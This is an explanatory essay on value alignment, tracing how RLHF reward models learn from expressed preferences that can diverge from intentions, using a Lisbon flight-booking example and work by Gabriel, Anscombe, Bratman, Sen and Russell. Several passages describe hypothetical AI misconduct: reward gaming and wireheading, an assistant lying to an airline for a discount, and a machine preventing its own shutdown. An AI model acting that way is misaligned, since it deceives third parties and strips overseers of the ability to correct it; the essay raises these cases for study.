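# Value alignment and the gap between expressed preferences and intentions

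## What is the value alignment problem, and how are objectives learned?

Value alignment is the problem of ensuring that the objective a machine learns matches what people intend. An objective is whatever designers build or train a system to achieve, and in machine learning they usually write it as a quantity to maximise. Designers can't give a machine an intention directly, so they work from evidence of what people want, such as an instruction, a rating or a choice between two answers. That evidence is partial and sometimes wrong, so a system can score very well on the objective it learned and produce something nobody intended.

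### A flight to Lisbon

Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant to book her a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday. Her sister is getting married there at noon on Saturday. She wants to arrive rested and would rather not spend much, but she mentions only the price, the city and the day. The assistant finds two itineraries. A direct flight costs £95 and lands on Friday afternoon. The other costs £60, leaves on Friday evening and lands at ten on Saturday morning, after a night in Frankfurt airport.

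The assistant is an agent, a system that takes in a situation and acts on it. Its policy is the rule by which it picks its actions. A reward function gives each outcome or output a numerical score for how good it is. For this task, it might give the direct flight a 2 and the overnight itinerary a 0.5. The objective is to maximize the expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) maps these terms onto language models. The situation is the prompt, the action is the response, and the policy assigns a probability to every response the model could give to that prompt. Reinforcement learning in general adds up rewards over a long run of actions, but much of the work on language models simplifies this to one prompt, one response and one score.

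The alignment problem can then be seen as having four parts: what a person intends, what they express, what the reward model learns, and what the trained policy does. The woman intends to be awake at a wedding, but she expresses "cheap" and "Friday". A reward model is a network that predicts which output a person would prefer. It learns from expressed preferences, though mostly not hers. Developers train it largely on the choices of annotators, who are paid to compare or rate outputs and have to guess what somebody making that request would want. The policy then buys a ticket. The main subject here is the gap between intention and expression, and how that gap affects the reward model. A policy can also go wrong with a perfectly good reward model, but that is a large field of its own.

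### Why designers stopped writing the reward by hand

An obvious reward function for the flight is minus the price. Under it, the best booking is the cheapest ticket on sale, even if it lands after the wedding. A designer who notices this can subtract something for each hour of travel, but must then decide how many pounds an hour is worth. The designer must also account for baggage fees, airports sixty miles from the city, and transit visas. Each patch deals with a failure that somebody has already thought of. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose framing of the problem has been the most influential, built a critique of fixed objectives on this difficulty. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 conference paper, describes the alternative that many designers took. Because they could not specify precisely which behaviour they wanted, they tried to learn an approximation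 of the true reward function. The paper warns that optimising the approximation can also be dangerous, for instance when it leaves out side effects.

Hand-written rewards also have a subtler fault. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a designer may penalise layovers because they believe avoiding them gets travellers there rested, even though travellers don't mind layovers in themselves. If the direct flight left at four in the morning and the connecting one included a night in a hotel, the penalty would favour the more tiring trip. Marklund and colleagues make clear that learning the reward from people doesn't remove this problem, because the people supplying the evidence hold such beliefs too.

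For open-ended text, developers don't have even a bad formula to start from, because nobody knows how to write "tactful" as a function of a string of words. Developers do train systems to imitate model answers written by people, but Liu and colleagues note that good demonstrations are expensive, that a fixed set of them does not adapt when preferences change, and that properties such as tone or harmlessness seldom have a single correct response to imitate. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, and the method that now dominates relies on such comparisons.

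### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that a reward model predicts people will prefer. It starts with a model that developers have pretrained on a lot of text and then, usually, fine-tuned on human-written answers. Below, π₀ denotes this starting model's policy.

Developers first collect comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on 21 language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check recent sources. The participant preferred the second answer. This comparison contributes one bit to training, which doesn't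 record whether the participant cared about the right name, liked the caution, or just took the longer answer to be the more careful one.

Some datasets record more than which response people preferred. *RRC* (2026) trains reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 labelled comparisons in which people also wrote feedback on the responses. One kind of reward model learned only from the preferences, while another also learned from the written feedback.

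The next step is to turn comparisons into scores. The standard tool is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, and r(x, A) is the score the reward model gives A as an answer to x. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number z into a probability, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the direct flight scores 2 and the overnight itinerary 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula predicts that annotators will choose the direct flight about 82% of the time. It treats the remaining 18% as noise, even if some of those annotators were thinking of a traveller with only £60.

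Training estimates the scores from the annotators' choices. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score. They then adjust the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which means maximising the average of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all comparisons.

The formula uses only differences in score, so adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A reward model can therefore rank two itineraries correctly without containing any information about whether either is acceptable. If both arrived too late for the ceremony, annotators would still pick one, and the model would be fitted to that choice as usual.

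The formula is also a human model, that is, an assumption about how people's aims produce their behaviour. It is the two-option case of Boltzmann-rational choice, in which people choose better options more often, with random error. If their errors are systematic instead, the scores treat those errors as preferences. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces the justification for using a single score to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. Under the theorem, one utility function can represent all of a person's preferences if they satisfy a few axioms, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). The lecture concludes that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF. The scores may still predict most of people's choices as a rough summary, but the theorem doesn't justify relying on them.

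Last comes the policy. Developers want responses with high scores, but they also charge the policy for straying from where it started. They look for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

E is the average over prompts x from the training set and the responses y that π gives to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over the same prompts and responses, of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as π shifts towards responses that π₀ rarely gave. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from π₀.

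This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the starting probability of each response by e raised to the power of its score divided by β, then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof rewrites the penalised objective for any single prompt as β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ q ), where q is the right-hand side of the formula. The first term does not depend on π. A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best π is q.

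Suppose the starting model, going by the word "cheap", books the overnight itinerary 90% of the time and the direct flight 10%, and the scores are 0.5 and 2 as before. Training raises the direct flight's share to about 33% with β = 1 and 69% with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1, the trained policy books the overnight itinerary fewer than three times in a million. For any β, a response that has zero probability under π₀ still has zero probability after training.

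Developers cannot compute Z(x) in practice because it sums over every possible text. They approximate the solution with algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization, which samples responses, scores them and changes the policy in small steps. Another method, Direct Preference Optimization, rearranges the formula to express the score in terms of the policy. Z(x) cancels when this expression is put into the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. This method still relies on the same assumptions about people.

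The penalty is there because the reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers want. Liu and colleagues separate the learned score from the true utility of a response, which nobody observes. A reward model can be accurate on average over the annotators' comparisons and still overrate some kinds of response, and optimisation pushes the policy towards those. As the policy changes, it also produces outputs that were rare or absent in the comparisons, so accuracy on the comparisons is little guarantee of accuracy on the new outputs. Staying close to π₀ limits both problems, but it cannot correct a score that is wrong about ordinary responses. If annotators reliably took "cheap" to mean the lowest fare, a policy could choose the Frankfurt option without moving away from π₀ at all.

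### Two meanings of "learned objective"

The phrase "learned objective" can mean the reward model's scores, which anyone who has the network can query, or whatever goals the trained policy acts on, and the two can differ. The formula above gives the probabilities of outputs but doesn't describe how the network produces them. For example, an assistant that books direct flights might be tracking arrival times, or it might have picked up a habit of choosing short itineraries, and both could lead to the same bookings on the training prompts.

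Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has objected since 2022 to the common assumption that a system trained on reward will come to pursue reward. Turner argues that the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen the computations that led to it. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the routines for recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin, and the robot may end up with tidying as its goal rather than the reward signal. Turner adds that selecting for high reward does not necessarily produce a system that pursues reward, because it selects equally for everything that accompanied reward in training. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, cites the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than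 in 2022, because language models already have the concept of reward from pretraining and later training could strengthen reasoning about it, but still does not expect it to emerge spontaneously from ordinary training.

Turner's objection applies only to the last step, so the earlier steps can still go wrong. A reward that favours the wrong itinerary does harm whether the policy learns to pursue the reward or only acquires the habits that the reward strengthened. From here on, "learned objective" means the reward model's scores, except where the discussion is explicitly about the policy's own goals.

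### Human comparisons in 2026

RLHF is no longer the only source of reward. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still calls it the dominant paradigm and stresses how much power it gives annotators. But where software can check an answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers often reward correctness directly. Elsewhere, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the two dominant forms of supervision are preference comparisons and rubrics (written lists of criteria). *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training in which an AI judge assesses a response on each criterion in a rubric and the results are combined into one score, so the reward depends heavily on the judge's quality.

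AI judges can also make the comparisons. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic pioneered, a model uses written principles to pick the better of two responses. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) extends this by giving a judge the entire constitution of Anthropic's Claude models and asking which of several responses fits it best. Liu and colleagues report that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost, though many systems keep some human supervision as a reference point.

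The companies' own accounts suggest a mixture. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes post-training aimed at the values in the constitution. It also reports that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", but doesn't give the proportions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training summary for the next version, which came out in November.

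All of these substitutes still depend on people, because somebody has to write the constitution, the rubric or the test. A developer could give the flight assistant one point if the ticket goes to Lisbon, leaves on Friday and costs less than £70. That reward is perfectly checkable, but it would give the point to the trip with a night in Frankfurt and not to the direct flight.

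## How can what people say or choose differ from what they intend?

Giving a point for any Friday ticket to Lisbon under £70 rewards something the woman asked for, but "what she wants" is ambiguous. People who agree that a machine should do what its user wants can still disagree about which ticket it should buy. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguished six things an assistant could follow: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and values. Gabriel uses "values" to mean what the assistant morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

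### One request, six answers

With a few more facts about the Lisbon trip, all six differ. The woman flew with the same airline on her last nine trips and collects its points. Its Friday flight costs £140. Air traffic controllers in Lisbon have called a strike from noon on Friday, which she hasn't heard about, and a £110 flight lands there at eleven that morning. She has an ear infection bad enough that flying could damage her hearing, but she would go anyway. The assistant pays with her employer's card by default, and she is happy with that.

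| What the assistant follows | What it looks at | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The words "cheap", "Lisbon" and "Friday" | Books the £60 trip through Frankfurt |
| Expressed intentions | Her purpose, which is to be awake at the wedding without spending much | Books the £95 direct flight |
| Revealed preferences | Nine earlier bookings | Books her usual airline at £140 |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she knew about the strike | Books the £110 morning flight |
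| Interests | Her hearing | Urges her to see a doctor before it books anything |
| Values | What is owed to her employer as well as to her | Refuses to charge the trip to the company |

A designer could defend any of these as giving her what she wants. The label "expressed intentions" is a little misleading, because Gabriel defines it as the agent doing what the person intends, and this woman never expressed the part that matters. It also sounds like "expressed preference", which covers both what economists call stated preferences, which people give in words or ratings, and revealed preferences, which they show by what they choose. An annotator's comparison is closer to a stated preference, although it looks like a choice, because the annotator doesn't have to live with the outcome, such as a night in Frankfurt.

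Gabriel objects to every candidate. A system that follows instructions may take them too literally, which is how the £60 ticket came about. Intentions are a better guide, but to grasp them a system may need the understanding of culture and institutions that people use without noticing when they interpret each other's words. A fast system will also face situations for which its user has formed no intention, and some intentions are misinformed or cruel.

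Revealed preferences are practical to use because a machine can observe them. However, they are reliable only for the kinds of choice people actually face, and none of the nine earlier trips was to a wedding. People also choose things that harm them, and some of their preferences are about how other people should live. Finally, Gabriel worries that people adapt to deprivation, and quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote that someone with few opportunities and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone luckier. A machine that learned from that person's choices would keep offering them very little.

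Informed preferences remove the ignorance, but somebody has to decide how to correct the preferences people actually show, so the machine is no longer just learning from what it observes. Full information doesn't rule out bad ends either. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a person can know all the facts, reason perfectly well about means, and still want to hurt themselves or somebody else. Interests have a different problem, since stealing may be in a person's interest without their being entitled to steal. Values can handle that case, at the price of having to settle which values and who picks them. (Whether intent should be the target at all is a dispute of its own.)

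*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. A designer may still end up targeting revealed preferences through the choice of training method. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) matches methods to the alignment targets on Gabriel's list. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, targets revealed preferences. Methods that try to remove the effects of cognitive biases arguably target informed preferences.

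### Intentions and rankings

RLHF uses rankings as its evidence. An intention differs in kind from a position in a ranking, and philosophers of action have explained fairly precisely why.

Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) describes a man going round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might match word for word, but they differ in where the mistake lies when a list and the shopping disagree. In the passage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* quotes in full, the man's list has butter on it but he has bought margarine. He made the mistake in the shop, and he can't fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. If the detective's list doesn't match what the man bought, the mistake is in the list, and the detective should change it.

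Like the detective's list, a reward model is based on what people choose. When a choice differs from the intention behind it, training moves the model's scores towards the choice. Suppose the woman is in a hurry and mistakenly buys the overnight ticket herself. A system that learns from purchases would treat this as evidence that she likes Frankfurt.

Encyclopedias give different accounts of Anscombe's contrast. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) describes it as one of "direction of fit". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the familiar version of that idea, about beliefs and desires, to John Searle in 1975, and presents Anscombe as distinguishing between knowing something by believing what is already true and knowing it by intentionally doing it. On both readings, the man's list sets a standard that his shopping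 can fail to meet, and the comparison with reward models depends only on that point.

Anscombe also brought out the purpose of an action by repeatedly asking "Why?". A man is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water to fill the house's supply. Each answer redescribes the same action in terms of a further aim. Similarly, the woman is booking a Friday flight because she wants to be in Lisbon on Saturday, and she wants to be there for her sister's wedding. An instruction usually contains only one link of such a chain. Nobody could work out from the word "Friday" that, if every Friday flight sold out, a Thursday flight might do but a Saturday evening one would be useless.

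Michael Bratman's account of intention explains what a ranking leaves out. *Two Faces of Intention* rejects the view that an intention is just a combination of desires and beliefs. Bratman calls people "planning creatures", who often settle what they will do well in advance. In the theory that grew from this, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), an intention is a commitment that a person tends to keep without reconsidering it and uses as a starting point for reasoning about means. Someone who intends to go to a wedding has a reason to look up flights that someone who would merely like to go may not have. People usually start with partial plans and fill them in as they go, but the plans have to be consistent with each other and with what the person believes.

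The difference between preference and intention is clearest when two options tie. Suppose the woman likes two Lisbon hotels equally, picks one, and tells her mother to meet her in its lobby. She still likes the other hotel just as much, but she no longer has any use for a room there. Bratman used cases like this against Donald Davidson, who had equated intending an action with judging it desirable overall. If "desirable" means better than every alternative, she could never settle on either hotel. If it only means no worse than the alternatives, she could intend to sleep in both, which makes no sense once she knows she can't. A designer could make a reward function favour the right hotel by adding points for sticking to the plan, but the assistant would first have to learn that there was a plan.

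People can also intend to do something they think is worse than an alternative. A smoker may conclude that quitting would be better and still decide to go on smoking. Doing what someone intends therefore does not always mean doing what they think is best, and they may also be wrong about what is best.

Plans are partial, so a person may have no intention about a particular choice. Gabriel infers from Bratman's work that a fast-moving system could face choices that its user's explicit intentions only partly guide. The woman has probably formed no view about aisle seats. If the assistant asks, she will answer, but she may be making up the preference on the spot.

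### What listeners add to the words

People routinely act on other people's unstated purposes. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard explanation in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Listeners assume that a speaker is being cooperative, which means roughly that the speaker gives as much information as the exchange needs and no more, believes what they say, keeps to the point and is clear. When the literal words don't seem to meet these expectations, listeners look for a meaning that would.

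In Grice's example, a man standing by a stopped car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't literally say that the garage is open or has petrol, but mentioning it would be pointless otherwise, so the man concludes that the passer-by thinks he can fill up there. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature. The speaker can cancel it without contradiction, for instance by adding that the garage may be shut.

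If the woman had mentioned the wedding and when it was, a good travel agent would have reasoned the same way. The wedding is relevant to a ticket order only if it affects when she arrives and in what state, so the agent would avoid the night in Frankfurt, or at least ask about it. She could cancel that inference by adding that she didn't mind arriving exhausted.

She didn't mention the wedding, and Grice's assumptions support two opposite readings of that omission. A listener might reason that if she cared about sleep, she would have said so. But people leave out what seems too obvious to say as well as what doesn't matter to them, and a listener needs background knowledge to tell which is the case. Her brother, who is going to the same wedding, could tell at once, but an annotator who has only the prompt could not.

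### What economists read from a choice

Economists have a respectable reason to ignore people's purposes. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on what people buy, without making claims about their psychology. The main requirement was consistency. If somebody buys A when they could have afforded B, they should not buy B at another time when they could afford A. If their purchases pass a somewhat stronger version of this test, an economist can describe them as maximising a utility function, which will predict their later purchases reasonably well as long as they stay consistent.

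*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach that promises to infer what a person prefers, and even how strongly, directly from their choices. Machine learning adopted this idea along with its mathematics. Inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF both assume that people approximately maximise some reward, and many recommender systems assume that users find most rewarding whatever they are most likely to engage with. The paper objects that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, and a utility function doesn't contain the reasons.

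Sen had attacked the economic version decades earlier. *Rational Fools* (1977) includes a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this was unfair. He admits that he would have taken the small one himself, so the second boy asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. The second boy is treating a choice as a preference, but the first would have taken the small apple out of good manners while wanting the large one. Sen called this commitment, which means acting on a principle even though something else would leave one better off. Taking the small apple would have shown an observer the boy's manners, not which apple he wanted.

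Habit loosens the link further. The woman's nine bookings with one airline could be nine decisions, or one decision and eight repetitions.

John Harsanyi, another economist, kept the idea of preference but distinguished two kinds. In a 1977 essay, he called the preferences people show in their behaviour "manifest preferences", including any based on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. A person's "true preferences" are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted to judge social policy by people's true preferences, excluding antisocial ones such as those arising from sadism or envy.

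Gabriel's informed preferences closely resemble Harsanyi's true preferences and share a problem with them. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) accept in *Full-Stack Alignment* that such "laundered" preferences improve on raw behaviour, which mixes a person's values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. But preference theory gives no way to determine what counts as full information, or which conditions are bad enough to discount a choice, so those judgments have to come from outside the theory.

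True preferences, the ones a person would have if fully informed, also differ from intentions. A woman who knew her marriage would last four months might prefer to save her money, but the actual woman doesn't know this and has no intention of saving it.

### Where the gap comes from

The most common cause is an incomplete statement. A tenant asks an assistant to shorten a lease to one page but doesn't mention that they have to decide tonight whether to sign it. The assistant drops the clause about penalties for leaving early. The tenant left out the purpose that made this clause more important than the rest, although the request was sincere and they had no false beliefs about leases.

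When the gap comes from a false belief, explaining the request more fully doesn't close it. A man with a cold asks for antibiotics because he intends to get better and believes they will help, but they do nothing against the viruses that cause colds. A longer explanation would only make his request for antibiotics clearer.

People also slip. Someone who accidentally clicks the button next to the right one has made what Anscombe would call a mistake in performance, and will usually say it was a mistake if asked. Weak will is harder to classify. A woman sets an alarm for six so that she can go running, but at six she switches it off and goes back to sleep. She intends to switch it off, even though doing so goes against what she resolved the night before. Anyone who wants to serve her intentions has to decide which intention counts.

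In other cases the person has the relevant facts but doesn't stop to think about them. A couple choose the cheaper of two boilers although the running costs are printed on both labels, and within three winters they have paid more than they would have for the more expensive one. They would have chosen differently if they had added up the running costs. The same can happen to anyone who rates advice as soon as they've read it.

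Finally, people adjust their answers to suit whoever is listening. A dinner guest who dislikes the fish calls it delicious out of politeness. A resident who wants a new station tells a transport survey that she would use it every day, even though she wouldn't, because she knows that planners count the answers.

Slips mostly go in different directions, so a large sample reduces their effect. The other causes can push many people in the same direction, and a larger sample then makes the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. These causes also affect statements and choices differently. Politeness influences what people say in company more than what they click on alone, while impulse probably influences clicks more. Comparing statements with choices can therefore reveal a gap without showing which one misrepresents what people intend.

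### A comparison on Twitter

Social media is useful for this comparison because platforms rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as replies, reposts and time spent looking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so that they couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent.

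Some people took part more than once, so there were 1,730 completed surveys in total. Milli and colleagues report in the preprint's supplement that the two sets shared an average of 2.35 tweets out of ten.

Overall, people rated the algorithm's selection very slightly higher than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). For political tweets, they rated it 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm picks the tweets. Time spent therefore suggested that the algorithm was giving people what they wanted, but their ratings barely supported that overall and contradicted it for political tweets.

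The effects are modest. The participants were online crowd workers willing to install an extension, and they were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit tested what a ranking system selected after learning from engagement. It did not compare each person's clicks with their own answers, but what it tested is arguably closer to the alignment problem.

A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), did look at people's own behaviour. It compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) professed with the values a language model detected in posts. Posts from accounts they followed matched their professed values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The correlation for the values the algorithm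 amplified was −0.15. Users' likes and reposts agreed with their professed values, but their replies hardly did.

People often reply to argue, and X's ranking may weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A system that treats an angry reply as a sign of interest will show people more posts that anger them. Epstein and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation that still needs a causal test. Their evidence on individual engagement comes from only 149 people, and in their replication the mismatch held for Democrats, while Republicans showed a slight match.

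### Whether to believe the words or the choices

The survey answers may not show what people really wanted, and the engagement may not have been a lapse. Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose more than what they say. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that statements may fail to predict behaviour, and that respondents may give the answer they think a researcher hopes for. Respondents also give up nothing by choosing one answer over another. Someone who tells a university that they would rather not see furious tweets about the other party has given the respectable answer, but may open the app that evening looking for them.

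The audit contains some evidence that what people say they want can also be a flawed guide. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by the answers that person had given, and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets from the other side, and hostility fell mostly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. With only twenty tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by favouring the less hostile ones, hostility fell without the loss of tweets from the other side. That improvement came from a standard the researchers added, which was not contained in people's answers or their engagement.

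Milli and colleagues would use stated preferences alongside engagement. That seems right, but it leaves open what to do when the two conflict. Suppose the woman tells her assistant that she hates overnight flights, but it finds that she has booked six of them. She may be wrong about her own preferences, or she may have booked those flights because she couldn't afford others.

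## Why does Russell treat human behaviour as evidence and not as the objective?

When the woman says she hates overnight flights but has booked six of them, Stuart Russell would have her assistant treat both her words and her bookings as clues. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, argues that a machine should serve what people want while remaining unsure what that is, and should learn about it from what they say and do. The argument goes like this:

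1. In the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds actions that achieve it.
2. People cannot state their objectives completely and correctly.
3. A more capable machine does more harm with a wrong objective.
4. So machines should pursue people's objectives while being uncertain what those objectives are.

The fourth line doesn't follow from the first three alone. Somebody who accepted them could also conclude that nobody should build very capable machines, or that people should work harder at stating objectives. Russell also has to show that uncertainty makes a machine safer, and the main support for this claim is a small mathematical model called the off-switch game.

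### King Midas and Norbert Wiener

In the Greek legend, King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. As Russell tells it, his food, drink and family turned to gold too, and he died in misery and starvation. Midas had said what he wanted as far as he had thought about it. He made no exceptions for food and family, which would have seemed too obvious to mention even if he had thought of them.

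The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning about automation in 1960, which Russell quotes in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. If people use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", Wiener wrote, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire. The inability to interfere matters as much as the choice of purpose, because a wrong purpose is much less dangerous when somebody can step in. In 1964 Wiener added that incomplete views of human purpose had been fairly harmless only because people lacked the technical means to carry them out.

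Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that the standard model extends beyond AI, since control theorists minimise costs and economists maximise utility in much the same way. It makes sense to call people intelligent when their actions achieve their own objectives. Russell thinks the mistake was to apply that definition to machines, whose objectives somebody else has to supply.

Russell illustrates the second premise with a self-driving car. If a passenger tells it to get to the airport as fast as possible, it drives at 180 miles an hour. If the passenger adds that it must obey the speed limit, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic. After enough added rules, it drives roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry. Russell accepts that this kind of patching can work for cars, because their mistakes are local and engineers can find many of them in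 simulators and on test drives. But patching relies on people surviving failures and learning from them, which might not be possible with a system that has global reach.

The third premise depends on how optimisation works. A machine will give up any amount of something its objective leaves out for a small gain in something the objective counts, and a more capable machine has more ways to make that trade. An assistant that minimises the fare and can only search for tickets will send the woman through Frankfurt. If it can also write emails, it might get her a bereavement discount by telling the airline that her sister has died. Russell argues that a capable machine also has a reason to prevent interference, whatever its objective, because it can't achieve the objective once somebody has turned it off.

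The support for this premise is mostly arguments and imagined cases. The real case Russell relies on is social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks are supposed to have made users more predictable by making their politics more extreme. The Twitter audit supports only part of this, because it didn't test whether the angrier tweets changed anybody's politics.

### Three principles

Russell offers three principles as a guide for researchers, and says explicitly that they aren't laws for machines to follow:

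1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it doesn't know for certain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" in an unusually broad sense. He means the kind a person would express if they could watch two films, each showing in full a life they might lead from now on, and then say which life they would rather have. *If We Succeed* calls these preferences among "lotteries over complete futures", where each possible future has a probability, because nobody can choose a future with certainty.

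Two itineraries on a screen only partly describe the futures they would lead to. Russell imagines a school-leaver whose careers adviser asks her to choose between "librarian" and "coal miner". She can reasonably reply that she doesn't know, because she can't tell much from either job title about the life she would have. Russell concludes that choices between such incomplete descriptions are indirect evidence of a person's preferences, not the preferences themselves. An annotator who picks one of two answers is in a similar position.

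Of the targets on Gabriel's list, this is closest to informed preferences, since the films leave nothing out. People can have such preferences without knowing it. When his book came out, Russell had deliberately not tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage, but he holds that there was already a fact about whether he would like it. A machine might even learn a person's preference before the person does, for instance from their genes.

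The third principle ties these preferences to something a machine can observe. Russell argues that it would probably be meaningless to say a preference existed if it made no difference to any choice a person made or might make. "Behaviour" here includes commands, requests and failures to act, and even the objects and institutions people have built.

Behaviour is only evidence because preferences are just one of its causes. A machine can reason back from behaviour to preferences with Bayes' rule:

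P(preferences | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | preferences) × P(preferences)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(preferences) is the prior, the probability the machine gave to each possible set of preferences before it saw the behaviour. P(behaviour | preferences) is the probability, according to the human model, that someone with those preferences would behave this way.

The woman who booked six overnight flights may like flying overnight, or she may hate it but be unable to afford daytime flights. Suppose the bookings are equally likely either way, and that she would complain about such flights 80% of the time if she hated them and 5% of the time if she liked them. Starting from even odds, the machine should be about 94% sure after her complaint that she hates them. It should then look for a daytime flight she can afford. If it copied her bookings, it would never look for one, and if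 it only obeyed the complaint, it might find one that costs £300.

Treating behaviour as evidence is also Russell's answer to the worry that machines will pick up people's vices. An official might take bribes, for example, because his salary won't pay for his children to go to university. A machine that treats the bribes this way would learn that he badly wants them to have an education, and look for an honest way to help.

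### Why a reward signal is not the reward

If human behaviour is evidence of what people want, so is a rating that a person gives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called the reward signal after an action, and its objective is to maximise that number. This is harmless when the number comes from the rules of a board game that the system can't change, but when it comes from a person, the system could raise it by influencing the person. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains and kept pressing until they collapsed.

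Russell argues that the environment can never supply the reward itself, only information about it. When somebody gives a machine a score, their choice of number is evidence, possibly noisy, of what they prefer. Suppose the woman's assistant asks for a rating as soon as it has booked her ticket, when she has seen the £60 fare but hasn't yet spent a night in Frankfurt airport. Asking then makes sense if the objective is a high rating, but as evidence the rating shows only that she likes low fares, so an assistant trying to learn her preferences would do better to ask on Sunday. Tampering with her answers would only destroy information it needs. Russell adds that the machine must serve the preferences she had originally, because otherwise it could still gain by changing them to make her easier to please.

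RLHF only partly follows this advice. Developers treat annotators' choices as evidence when they train the reward model, but then train the policy on the reward model's scores as if they were the objective. Russell says the main difference between the two models of AI is whether the machine keeps receiving information about preferences while it runs.

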